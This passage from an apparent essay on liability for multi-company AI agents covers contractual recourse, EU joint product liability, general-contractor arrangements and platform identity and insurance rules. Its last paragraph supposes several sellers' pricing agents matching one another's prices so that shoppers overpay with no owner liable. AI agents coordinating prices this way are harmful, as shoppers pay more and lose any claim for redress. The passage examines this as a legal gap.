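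The customer can get the fee back without anyone identifying the faulty agent. Each business deals with the one it has a contract with, and the businesses can argue about the cause among themselves. Similarly, when several companies are liable for the same injury under the EU's product liability rules, the injured person can claim the full amount from any one of them. That company can then try to recover a share from the others.

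One company could also take responsibility for the whole job, as a general contractor does on a building site. The contractor hires the electricians and plumbers and answers to the client for their work. The owner of a coordinator agent could likewise promise to answer for the other companies' agents. That promise would come from the contract, not the coordinator, so a company could also make it for a group of peers.

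Contracts are less useful when an agent harms a stranger. The injured person may have to prove that a particular owner was careless, which is difficult if each company has only its own agent's logs. They may not even be able to find the owner, as with the account used to attack XZ. A platform that lets agents deal with strangers could require each owner to verify their identity and carry insurance. The platform would then know whom to contact, and the insurance could pay for some of the harm.

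EU competition law forbids companies to agree on prices or coordinate them in other ways, but each company may generally watch its rivals' public prices and respond to them. If several sellers' agents match prices only in this way, a shopper who overpays as a result might have no claim against any of the agents' owners, even if every owner can be identified and is insured.
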